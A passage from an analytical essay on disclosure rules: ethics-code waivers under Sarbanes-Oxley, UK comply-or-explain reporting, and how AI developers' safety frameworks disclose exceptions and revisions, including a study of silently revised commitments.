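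The prediction is still plausible. Rodrigues (2009), in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, quotes a handbook for lawyers that advised "the less frequently a [c]ompany needs to grant waivers, the better", though it also warned against drafting a code solely for that purpose. But Rodrigues also cites Joshua Newberg, who judged that codes had changed only modestly in response to Section 406. Enron's code let the chief executive approve conflicts two years before Congress acted, which is further evidence that weak wording came before the law. The safest conclusion is that the law gave companies a reason to keep such clauses, and perhaps to add them.

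Rodrigues and Stegemoller's draft also suggested that a code that omits related-party deals might itself violate Section 406, because it would not meet the Act's definition of a code of ethics. The reply on Truth on the Market calls this a stretch and reports no known court decision or SEC ruling that supports it. The objection seems right, given how much of a code's content the SEC left to companies. But it makes the rule look worse, since most of the omissions that Rodrigues and Stegemoller found would then be lawful.

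### The waivers that companies did report

Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected every Section 406 waiver that public companies filed with the SEC in the six years after the Act, and found 36, or about six a year.

Rodrigues's earlier article shows what such filings contain. In the first half of 2007 only four companies reported waivers on Form 8-K:

- American Capital let two officers set up plans for trading its shares during a "blackout", a period when insiders may not normally trade.
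- National Coal allowed the sale of a single block of shares to one institutional investor outside the permitted period.
- Open Solutions let its chief executive give shares to charity during a blackout, for tax reasons.
- PriceSmart disclosed that its managers sometimes flew on a private plane that some of its officers and stockholders partly owned, and that it had bought a one-sixteenth interest in a jet from a company its management owned.

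Rodrigues calls the four waivers "routine, innocuous, and mundane". PriceSmart's waiver is the most similar to Enron's, because insiders were on both sides of the deal, but PriceSmart reported paying no more than the market price for the flights.

A few later waivers were more substantial. CCH's *Registrants Disclosing Amendments or Waiver of a Code of Ethics Provision* (2011), written by researchers who monitor SEC filings, describes one that Nautilus, a fitness equipment company, granted in September 2010. Nautilus was selling notes, a form of debt, to buyers that its chairman and chief executive controlled. It waived the code "to the extent that" his control might be a conflict of interest, which let it report the deal without admitting a conflict. Hollin could word a waiver for the foundry the same way, and its shareholders would at least know about the castings.

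Counting only Item 5.05 filings misses some waivers. Gran Tierra Energy reported one in 2010 under "Other Events", a different item of the same form. It concerned a director who was also chief executive of the company on the other side of a proposed agreement, and Item 5.05 does not cover directors as such. CCH thinks the website option probably explains the small number of filings, and Compliance Week, a trade publication, also reported that companies had generally disclosed their waivers online.

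The website option probably explains part of the shortage, but it is hardly a defence of the rule, because few investors will see notices that are spread across thousands of company websites and may disappear after a year. It also does not explain the 70 instances in which, under the company's code, there was no waiver to post.

### Whether investors noticed

If waivers revealed serious conflicts, one would expect a company's share price to fall when it announced a waiver. Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested this with *event studies*, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given the wider market's movement. They found that the market generally did not react to the waivers. They concluded that companies report only harmless matters this way and disclose the troubling ones more covertly, if at all.

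The descriptions of the 2007 waivers fit that conclusion, but a flat share price has other possible causes. Investors may already have known about the deal, or may have cared about it but thought it too small to affect the company's value. With only 36 announcements, an event study could also easily miss a modest effect.

*A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, a later and much larger study by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, examined all 2,121 Item 5.05 filings from 2004 to 2020. It used a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, and found four topics: minor updates and clarifications, the merging or splitting of codes, substantive changes, and waivers. Filings about waivers and substantive changes were longer and harder to read than the others.

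Cullinan and colleagues found no significant price reaction either, but trading volume and volatility changed significantly. This can happen when investors disagree about what news means. If some think a company has grown lax and others think an honest board is putting its records in order, the first group sells to the second, and the price may end up where it started. Cullinan and colleagues take the changes as a sign that the filings interest investors.

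That is a fair reading of the filings as a whole, but it offers little support for the waiver rule. Three of the four topics concern changes to the code, so investors could be reacting mostly to those. A company can also report several events on one Form 8-K, so investors may be trading on other news in the same filing, such as a new chief executive.

### One lease under two codes

The wording of a code can determine whether the public hears about a deal. Suppose Hollin's chief executive owns a property company, and Hollin wants to rent a warehouse from it for $400,000 a year. The independent directors review the rent, find it fair and approve the lease.

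Hollin's code might contain either of these rules:

- No officer may have a financial interest in a business that deals with Hollin.
- No officer may have a financial interest in a business that deals with Hollin, unless a committee of independent directors has approved the deal as fair.

Under the flat ban, the lease is a material departure and the directors' approval is a waiver, which Hollin must disclose within four business days. If the rule has an approval clause, the same vote means that the chief executive has followed the code, and Hollin has nothing to report under Item 5.05. Shareholders will probably learn of the lease from the next proxy statement, because the lease exceeds Item 404's usual $120,000 threshold, but that could be many months later.

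The approval clause does not remove the duty entirely. If the chief executive signs the lease without asking the committee, that is a departure under either rule. If the finance director finds out and does nothing, Hollin will eventually have granted an implicit waiver. But a company's executives can sign any number of such leases without creating a waiver to report, as long as they always ask the committee first.

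Enron's rule was of this kind, but with the chief executive in place of the committee. Rodrigues assumes that Section 406 would have forced Enron to disclose Fastow's waivers, and it would have if the board's votes were waivers, as the board described them. But if Enron's lawyers had known that the word "waiver" would trigger a public filing, they could have written "approval" on the slides and cited the code.

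### Why the gap stayed open

The SEC knew about the problem before it finished the rule, because a committee of the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, had raised it in a comment letter in December 2002. *Placebo Statutes?* (Langevoort, 2010), a securities law professor's reply to Rodrigues and Stegemoller, quotes the committee's position. If a company investigates conduct or interprets its code and decides that there was no violation, that decision should not count as a waiver, and the committee asked the SEC to say so in the text of the rule.

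The request was sensible if read narrowly. A board that investigates a rumour and finds it false has not excused anybody, and publicly reporting a "waiver" would mislead readers and harm an innocent officer. But the same reasoning protects a board that approves a real conflict under a clause that allows it, and Langevoort takes the letter to mean that such an approval is not a waiver. The SEC issued its definition the next month without settling the point. In Langevoort's view, this silence let the lawyers' reading stand, and that reading probably spread quickly as securities lawyers learned from one another. As of 2010, Langevoort knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged it.

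Rodrigues and Stegemoller blame companies and their lawyers for evading the rule, and the SEC for letting them. Langevoort puts more of the blame on Congress. Congress banned loans to senior executives elsewhere in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it neither banned conflicts like Fastow's nor required companies to disclose them promptly. It required only the disclosure of waivers, and "waiver" is ambiguous in a way that "approval" would not have been. Langevoort concludes that Section 406 was "mainly rhetorical", a gesture at a well-known scandal, and that few thoughtful observers had expected much from it. The SEC had a short deadline and far bigger rules to write.

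Langevoort also argues that a sound code need not forbid every conflict of interest. State corporate law generally accepts a deal between a company and its officer if the officer discloses the conflict and disinterested directors find the terms fair. If the chief executive's warehouse is the best one in town and has the lowest rent, a flat ban would make Hollin either rent a worse building or keep granting waivers until nobody took the ban seriously.

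This is a good defence of the approval clause but not of the reporting rule. Hollin's second rule is arguably better, since it describes how a careful board would behave, but the company with that rule reports less. When a law uses the firm's own wording to decide what the firm must disclose, the public learns equally little whether an exception is sensible or cynical.

Langevoort doubts that a stronger rule would have caught the worst cases, because people who mean to steal from their employer will not describe the theft accurately in a filing. A disclosure duty helps mainly afterwards, by giving investors a federal claim over what the insiders hid. Enron's investors may already have had such a claim, since Rodrigues reports Newberg's view that concealing Fastow's role could have been securities fraud even without Section 406. But Enron's directors approved the partnerships in recorded meetings,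 and a duty to publish those approvals within days might have made them ask more questions.

### Two proposed repairs

Madoka Mori proposed keeping the rule but changing what triggers it. *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* (Mori 2006) accuses some companies of a "hypertechnical" reading under which they never report approvals. Langevoort, citing the published version of the article, adds that Mori found one code that said an approval was not a waiver. Under the proposed instructions, a company would promptly disclose each time it approved a senior officer taking part in a transaction or activity that creates a conflict of interest. Hollin would then have to report the warehouse lease under either version of its rule, so it would gain nothing by adding an approval clause.

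Rodrigues and Stegemoller would replace the waiver rule with a requirement that companies immediately disclose any related-party transaction with the chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, whatever their codes say. This would cover unapproved deals as well as approved ones. It would also be easier to enforce, because officials would not have to interpret each company's code.

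The second rule is probably better for related-party deals, which a legislator can define in advance. But it makes the code irrelevant, so it is an ordinary disclosure rule and no longer part of a publication mandate. It does not help with promises that lawmakers could not have written themselves. Mori's version is easier to apply to other subjects, because it lets the firm set the standard and requires a report whenever someone uses the firm's power to make an exception.

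The SEC had already moved slightly towards prompter disclosure when Langevoort wrote. Another item of Form 8-K requires companies to report important contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and its instructions include material contracts with insiders. Rodrigues and Stegemoller doubt that companies comply well. Langevoort agrees with them that companies should at least flag contracts that involve a conflict of interest.

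The annual disclosures that made the cross-check possible may also change. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (November 2026) proposes amending Item 404 and other rules to reduce the burden on companies. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, one commissioner, Mark Uyeda, has suggested raising the transaction size above which companies must disclose related-party deals. With a higher threshold, more deals would appear in neither the proxy statement nor a waiver notice.

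### Exceptions in AI safety frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and has no procedure for excusing a particular model from a particular commitment, so a developer that skips a promised test breaks the law. The statute has no equivalent of Item 5.05, under which a company that waives its ethics code only has to disclose the waiver.

SB 53 is stricter in this respect, but it may produce less information. A developer that skips a test does not have to report a safety incident unless something goes wrong. The transparency report for a new model must not mislead readers about compliance, but it does not have to list the steps that the developer left out. The closest thing to a waiver notice in the state laws is the account of deviations in the Illinois audit report, but an auditor will write it, and only once a year.

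Because no lawful waiver is available, a developer that wants flexibility has good reason to write it into the framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test for biological risks before every release, and the testers fall two weeks behind. If the company releases the model anyway, it is in breach. If the framework adds "unless the head of safety determines that existing evidence is sufficient", the same release can comply. This exception works like Hollin's approval clause, and SB 53 does not require the developer to announce that the head of safety has used it.

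OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains an exception of this sort. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area of risk. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and to share information that supports this claim.

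Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

The argument for such clauses is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people make a weapon, a careful company that withholds a similar model may protect nobody and lose its influence over the industry. But the clauses also let the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits the damage only if the rival has some safeguards.

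OpenAI's clause is better than a typical approval clause in an ethics code because the company has to tell the public when it uses the clause. But the framework sets no deadline for that disclosure, and OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold. Enron's code likewise let the chief executive decide whether an officer's outside interest would harm the company.

A rule modelled on Mori's proposal could supply what the state laws lack. Whenever a developer relied on an exception in its framework, it would have a few days to publish the name of the model, the commitment it relaxed, and who made the decision. The developer could still write whatever exceptions it thought wise, but it could no longer use them secretly. It could redact details that would help an attacker, as SB 53 already allows for other documents.

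## Giving reasons under comply-or-explain codes

Companies report few waivers, partly because a firm that writes its own rule can also write exceptions into it. Under a comply-or-explain code, an outside body writes the rule, so Hollin could not add an approval clause to avoid disclosing its order for castings. It would have to publish its reasons for departing from the rule.

### From a British committee to European law

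The London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, set up Cadbury's committee in 1991 after several British companies had published healthy accounts and collapsed soon afterwards. The committee chose a code that allowed exceptions rather than a statute because it expected companies to obey a statutory minimum to the letter and neglect its spirit. The exchange's reporting requirement took effect in 1993.

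The FRC now maintains the code. Companies must apply its broad principles and explain how they did so. They must also either comply with its 41 more detailed provisions or explain why they have not. One provision limits a chair to nine years on the board. The UK Listing Rules require companies to disclose departures, as the lawyer Mike Flockhart notes in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, so a company that fails to do so breaks the terms of its listing.

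The European Union adopted the method in Directive 2006/46/EC, which required listed companies to publish a corporate governance statement each year, name the code they report against, and say which parts they depart from and why. Directive 2013/34/EU replaced the older accounting directives and kept this duty in Article 20. The EU never wrote its own code, because an expert group had advised in 2002 that the national codes were similar enough to rely on. *The Limits of Flexible Regulation* (Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts, 2013) reports that more than ninety countries and international organisations have introduced governance codes since the Cadbury code.

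Germany put the duty in Section 161 of its Stock Corporation Act in 2002. Each year a listed company's management board and supervisory board must declare whether they have followed, and are following, the recommendations of a government-appointed commission. At first the statute required them only to list the recommendations they did not follow. Parliament added the duty to give reasons in 2009.

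Section 406(a) of Sarbanes-Oxley works similarly for an American company that has no ethics code. But Congress did not include a model code, so the company only has to explain why it has no code of its own.

### Who judges the reasons

Nobody approves an explanation before the company publishes it. The version of Britain's Combined Code in force from 1998 to 2004 left explanations "for shareholders and others to evaluate". A shareholder who finds a reason weak can question the board, vote against a director or sell the shares. Many large investors take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings.

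Officials mostly check that an explanation exists. Under the EU directives, a company's auditor must confirm that the company has produced the governance statement but does not have to judge its reasons for departing from the code. The FRC reads a sample of annual reports each year and publishes general criticism, but it does not overrule a company's reasons. The Dutch government went a little further and set up a committee to survey how companies apply the national code. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as an admission that the market was not monitoring explanations well enough.

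Shareholders sometimes reject a detailed reason. In its 2002 annual report, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline explained at length why its executives' contracts required two years' notice when the code recommended one. It argued that one year's notice would make its pay less competitive and protect its intellectual property less if an executive left. In May 2003, its shareholders narrowly voted down the board's pay report, largely because of what the chief executive would receive if he were dismissed.

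### What a good explanation contains

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, count an explanation as good if it contains specific, verifiable facts about the company's circumstances. Two of their examples concern the provision that boards should name a senior independent director to whom people could take concerns about the chair.

BBA, an engineering and aviation group, wrote in 1998 that it had appointed three new non-executive directors (directors who do not work in the business) in the past twelve months, and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. Readers can check the appointments, and because the reason is temporary, a shareholder could fairly ask about it a year later. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", a reason that any company could give in any year and that no fact could disprove.

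An explanation can also sound specific but lack detail. Camelot, which ran Britain's National Lottery, stated in 2005 that its four departures from the code "arise from the unique nature of the company". Sanderson and colleagues quote this as an incomplete explanation, since Camelot did not say what made it unique or how that related to any of the four provisions.

The FRC asks for somewhat more than Arcot and colleagues do. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies justify their approach, state whether the departure is temporary, and show how the alternative still serves the code's principles. Hollin's explanation would meet these standards fairly well. It gives a reason that outsiders can check (the lack of another suitable foundry) and a safeguard (the accountant's review). It would be better if Hollin also stated when it would next look for another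 supplier.

A reason can meet the list's criteria and still be unconvincing. The FRC's own "more robust" example comes from a company that should have hired an outsider in 2021 to review its board's performance. The company explained that the board's membership kept changing, that a committee had considered the question every year and decided an outside review would be of limited benefit, and that it had used a third-party survey for its internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024. This explanation is specific and checkable, but it also shows that the board put off an outside review year after year, and the company promised only to decide again in 2025. A shareholder could reasonably object. Arcot and colleagues call their own classification optimistic because they did not ask whether a specific reason made business sense.

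### How often companies give real reasons

Arcot and colleagues give the most detailed numbers in their 2005 paper. They followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked eight provisions, including different people as chair and chief executive, one-year contracts for executives, and a committee of independent directors to set pay. This gave them 10,288 observations, each covering one provision at one company in one year.

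Companies complied in 85% of cases. In 1998 more than 90% of companies departed from at least one of the eight provisions, but by 2004 only 44% did. Companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the code required one. For a typical provision, Arcot and colleagues estimate that out of ten departures, two came with no explanation, six with an unconvincing one, and two with a genuine one. Companies did best when explaining why they had no senior independent director, giving specific reasons in more than 40% of cases.

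Specific explanations became more common after 2001, when Enron's collapse drew attention to governance. But individual companies' explanations hardly improved. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to compliance. Those with poor explanations switched sooner, which raised the average quality of the explanations that remained. The published version, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud's *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

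Other European countries had much the same problem. In 2009, the European Commission published a study it had paid for by RiskMetrics, a firm that advised investors. The researchers examined explanations from 270 listed companies in 18 member states and surveyed shareholders, directors' institutes and business associations, according to *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary by GUBERNA, the Belgian directors' institute. Regulators and institutional shareholders widely supported comply or explain, but the researchers saw clear room to improve the quality of information, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009). In a 2011 discussion paper, the Commission cited the study as showing that companies had not sufficiently explained more than 60% of their departures from their codes.

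That is somewhat better than the eight in ten that Arcot and colleagues' estimate implies for Britain. But the two teams judged sufficiency differently and studied different years, so the gap does not show that British companies gave worse explanations than other European companies.

*Uniformity as Response to Soft Law* (Hooghiemstra and van Ees, 2011) found that Dutch companies tended to be alike both in how far they complied and in the arguments they gave when they did not. A flexible code is meant to produce variety, since companies that depart from it to suit their own circumstances should give different reasons. Some of the similarity may be legitimate, because companies of similar size in the same country share some difficulties. Arcot and colleagues nevertheless treat variety as a sign of quality. Companies gave diverse reasons for having no senior independent director, while many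 companies with executives on the pay committee simply asserted that a change would not be in the company's interest.

### British reporting in 2025 and 2026

The FRC's annual reviews suggest that, until recently, fewer and fewer British companies were using the option to explain instead of comply. In the 2022 review, 73 companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision. The number fell to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024, and 25 out of a random sample of 100 in 2025.

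Part of the fall probably reflects real changes in conduct. One provision asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of the wider workforce, and for years many companies explained why they did not. In the 2025 review, only three gave such an explanation. By then the most common departures included temporary ones, such as an audit committee short of a member after a director left.

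The latest figures, however, show a rise in departures. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, counts 39 companies out of 100 with at least one departure. Chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large between two random samples of 100. But the review was the first under a revised code and the first to assess small companies separately, and small companies departed slightly more often. One year's rise therefore does not show that companies have become more willing to depart from the code.

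The FRC welcomed the increase. Mark Babington, its director of regulatory standards, said that the number of departures mattered less than whether investors got a clear and convincing explanation. Some companies described the risks of their approach and what they had done about them, but the FRC found the quality of explanations inconsistent, much as it had in earlier years.

### Bad reasons carry no penalty

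These results may arise because a company gains nothing by writing a better reason. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions that Arcot and colleagues studied. In 2004 it had no non-executive directors, no audit committee and no formal pay committee. It wrote that its directors were "mindful of the provisions" and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well.

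Then Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its 106 years, followed by three more. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. The shareholders intervened only after losing money, and they wanted different directors and showed little interest in getting a new explanation from the company.

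One company cannot show how common this is, but the wider sample fits. Arcot and colleagues found that companies giving poor reasons or none had lower share returns than the rest, so investors had something to gain from reading explanations and evidently did not read them closely. Ownership may have made this worse since then. A former supporter of comply or explain who worked at Standard Life Investments argues, in the IoD's *From principles to prosperity*, that index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to question them. (The IoD is Britain's Institute of Directors.)

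Reformers have mostly responded by asking investors to do more. The British code's 2003 revision asked institutional investors to consider explanations carefully and write to companies whose reasons they rejected. Two decades later, the FRC (2024) was still urging investors and proxy advisers to help improve explanations, which suggests that these requests have not worked very well.

Arcot and colleagues suggest removing the option to explain instead of complying where companies make poor use of it. For each provision, they compared the number of specific explanations with the number of missing ones. If good reasons are common, the option is probably letting companies adopt arrangements that suit them, but if missing reasons are more common, it mainly protects companies that have no reason for not complying. By this test, they saw little value in letting boards have too few non-executive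 or independent directors, and thought those two provisions could become compulsory. At least 95% of companies already complied with each.

An easier remedy would be to penalise companies that give no reason for departing from the code. An official needs to know the business to judge whether a reason is good, but can see at once when none is given. This penalty would deal with about a sixth of the departures in the British sample, though companies could still write what Reuters wrote.

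### Pressure to conform

Many company managers have the opposite complaint. Sanderson and colleagues held 48 interviews at large listed companies in Britain and Germany, mostly with British company secretaries and German in-house lawyers, who advise boards on their codes. They conclude that large companies tend to feel considerable pressure to be seen to comply fully, which may make the code's flexibility redundant.

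The FRC has come to a view similar to that of the managers interviewed, who may find it convenient to blame investors for a dull annual report. In guidance issued in 2026, which CAalley reposted, the FRC acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. GUBERNA's *About the monitoring studies* reports that the 2023 edition of a regular survey in Belgium found that companies explained departures in only a few cases and made limited use of their freedom.

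Compliance with a recommendation can be as empty as a bad explanation for departing from it. One German recommendation asked boards to set an age limit for their members, and a sceptical interviewee suggested setting it at 99. A company that did so would count as compliant. Another recommendation called for an audit committee smaller than the supervisory board. A small company whose board is already no bigger than a committee might sensibly have the whole board oversee the audit. It would count as departing from the code even though it had met the recommendation's purpose.

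The pressure to comply has limits. *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2013) examines how companies try to make their departures look legitimate, using the compliance records of 260 of the largest British and German companies. Only just over half of Britain's 30 largest companies, and 40% of Germany's, complied fully. Many chose to explain instead, even though firms this prominent face the closest scrutiny.

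The code is also meant to put some pressure on companies. Cadbury's committee wanted boards to change, and a chief executive who also chairs the board that supervises him should find that uncomfortable to justify. Pressure does harm only when a company gives up an arrangement that would have suited it better. Nobody knows how often that happens, because a company that complies does not have to say what it would have preferred. Arcot and colleagues looked for companies that had stopped complying with a provision and given a specific reason that was more than temporary, and found only one. Good exceptions may be rare, or companies with a good reason may have seen no benefit in writing it down.

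Investors can be both too lax, as one complaint has it, and too strict, as the other does, if they penalise departures without reading the reasons for them. Counting departures takes little effort, even for an adviser who covers thousands of companies, but judging an explanation means reading it and comparing it with what the company does. The accounting firm Mazars reports both problems in *Corporate Governance across the EU*, finding that explanations vary in quality and that shareholders and proxy advisers prefer companies to comply. If investors behave this way, a board has good reason to comply where it can and to spend little effort on its explanations where it cannot, which is roughly what the companies studied by Arcot and colleagues did.

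### The SEC's objection to "shaming disclosure"

In the United States, the chair of the SEC, Paul Atkins, has also complained about this pressure. In January 2026 he announced a full review of the SEC's main list of disclosure requirements, which includes the ethics-code rule (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). A month later, in a speech that John Jenkins describes in *Disclosure Reform* (2026), he criticised "disclose or comply" items that push companies towards particular governance practices by making the alternative embarrassing. His examples came from Item 407, which requires a company without a nominating or compensation committee to explain why it is appropriate not to have one. He called this "shaming disclosure" and argued that, without a mandate from Congress, the SEC should not use disclosure rules to enforce changing ideas of best practice.

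Atkins is right that a rule requiring only companies without a committee to explain themselves is not neutral about committees. But his objection is mainly about who may apply such pressure, and it does not show that the pressure leads to worse boards. The objection is also weaker against Section 406(a), because Congress itself ordered companies without an ethics code to give their reasons. It is stronger against the SEC's additions, such as extending the rule to chief executives.

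The review could still weaken the duty to explain. By July the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters, some of which proposed a "materiality overlay" that would let companies leave out anything on the list that was not material. Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that this might be helpful, and he ties materiality to investors' financial returns. If the overlay covered the ethics-code rule, a company could decide that its lack of a code did not affect returns, and then disclose neither the lack of a code nor the reason for it. Whether the SEC could apply an overlay to a disclosure that Congress ordered is a separate legal question.

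British evidence gives some reason to doubt Atkins's expectation that market forces will lead companies to disclose whatever else investors want to know. British companies had a published code, a duty to explain departures from it, and shareholders who were entitled to ask about them, but they still left about one departure in six unexplained.

### A standard from outside

Despite its faults, comply or explain lets outsiders see departures that a self-written code can hide. The FRC can count them because every company reports against the same provisions. A shareholder who has never heard of Hollin can read in its annual report which provisions it does not follow, and compare its reasons with those of other manufacturers. If Hollin had written its own code and left out purchases from relatives, its report would show no departure for it to explain.

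The state AI laws do not supply a standard code that developers must either follow or explain departing from. They require developers to address topics such as "thresholds", but do not recommend a particular approach that a developer could decline. The topic of industry standards and best practice comes closer, but the developer decides which practices to discuss and does not have to list the ones it rejected. The EU's code of practice contains detailed commitments, but a company that refuses to sign it does not have to publish where it departs from the code and why.

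An outside body could write such a code for AI developers, starting from the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues took from other industries and the best provisions that the twelve companies had already written. It would have to revise the code often, because testing methods change quickly, and worry about conformity more than Cadbury did. Long experience in company law had shown what happens when one person dominates a board, but nobody has comparable experience of which safeguards work on the most capable AI models, so a developer might conform by replacing an effective but unusual test with a standard one that does not work.

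Those are reasons to keep the first version short and to begin with practices that other industries have tried for decades, such as internal audit. Most of the twelve companies left internal auditors out of their frameworks, and none had to explain why. Under comply or explain, a developer could explain the omission by saying that an outside firm checks its safety work every year, and readers could then ask for the firm's name.

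## Disclosing changes to the code

Under comply or explain, an outside body controls the wording of the code, so a company that doesn't want to follow a provision has to disclose that it isn't following it. A company that wrote its own code can change the provision instead. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days later than its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed. That version of the policy required tests every three months, and the version Anthropic released that month required them every six months.

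Anthropic disclosed this change well. It gave the old rule, the new rule and its reason, which was that a short interval led to rushed tests. The original policy had also promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever safety measures fell behind. The new version changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found no mention of this second change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

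The third premise of a publication mandate is that readers can see revisions. If they can't, a firm can avoid breaking a promise by removing it first.

### Three duties to disclose a revision

Under Section 406, companies must disclose changes to an ethics code under much the same rules as waivers, with the same deadline and the same limits on which officers and subjects are covered. The SEC requires only "the nature of any amendment", so the company does not have to give a reason or quote the old wording.

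A notice can therefore be very general. In April 2024 the drug company Blueprint Medicines announced that it had, "among other things", updated its mission statement, listed international phone numbers for its compliance hotline and amended its section on fair competition "consistent with industry company practices". The notice refers readers to the full text of the new code, but they can't tell exactly what the company changed unless they saved the old one.

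Companies now file fewer Form 8-K notices about their ethics codes, and Cullinan and colleagues found that "updates and clarifications" had become the most common kind. The codes may have stabilized, but the researchers classified filings by their wording, so a company that loosened a rule and called it a clarification could be grouped with one that corrected a phone number.

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. After a "material modification", the developer must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public may be reading the old framework for up to a month after the company has replaced it. The law does not define a material modification, and it does not require developers to identify what they changed or to keep the old version online.

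The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more of its signatories. Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. The signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also assess the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests the framework is inadequate. The assessment must cover any times the company did not follow the framework, and why. Anyone who reads it could therefore see whether a company broke a rule shortly before relaxing it, as Anthropic did with its testing interval.

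| | Section 406 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Amendments affecting top executives and certain subjects | Material modifications | Every update |
| Firm must provide | The nature of the amendment | The new text and a justification | The new text and a changelog with "how and why", version number and date |
| Deadline | Four business days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Recipient | The public | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, unredacted |

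Suppose Hollin limits its ban on family purchases to those above $50,000. Under Section 406, it could announce that it had amended its provision on conflicts of interest. Under a rule like SB 53's, it would publish the new code and might explain that directors should concentrate on larger deals. In an EU-style changelog, it could add that it had "made the rule on family purchases more proportionate". All of these statements would be true, but shareholders wouldn't learn from them that the finance director could now buy $49,000 of castings from her brother.

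### Measuring silent revision

Stelling and colleagues scored each AI framework at a single point in time. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured whether outsiders could tell when the frameworks changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the companies had published about their revisions. Seven of the companies had released more than one labelled version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced the 710 commitments in twelve of these pairs. The other seven were left out, including five for which Anthropic had published a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked.

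A commitment is any statement that the company will, may or does follow some practice. Zhu counts a change to one as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly it binds the company ("will" is stronger than "may")
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a given result

Changing "we will test" to "we may test" counts, but moving a sentence to another section or rewording it without changing its force does not.

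For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. The change is *announced* if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partly announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is *silent*. With M for the number of material changes, P for those partly announced and S for those that are silent, the study defines two rates:

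- strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient silent revision rate = S / M

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it published a changelog with twelve items. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 unannounced. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 0.57. The lenient rate excludes them and is 10 / 42, or 0.24.

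OpenAI's changelog listed the clause that lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's release. It did not list the removal of a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which left only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It also omitted a new footnote under which models made by compressing or fine-tuning a less dangerous model would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

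Companies gave some account of what they had changed in eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict definition and 30% under the lenient one. For about a third of the changes, the company mentioned the general subject but not the specific change. Under the strict definition, the share of silent changes ranged from 48% in DeepMind's latest revision to 86% in Microsoft's.

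The other four revisions were xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them. Calculating a rate requires comparing an account of the changes with the text, so the pooled figures leave out xAI's 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. A company that announces looser security rules in one sentence may have changed six separate commitments. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Announcements are therefore more useful for finding which parts of a framework to check again than for learning whether a particular promise has changed.

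Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of these replacements made trivial corrections, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from the scope of its framework so that it no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones, only those that exceeded them. The new text was still labelled "version 1.1", like the one available a month earlier.

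### How reliable the coding is

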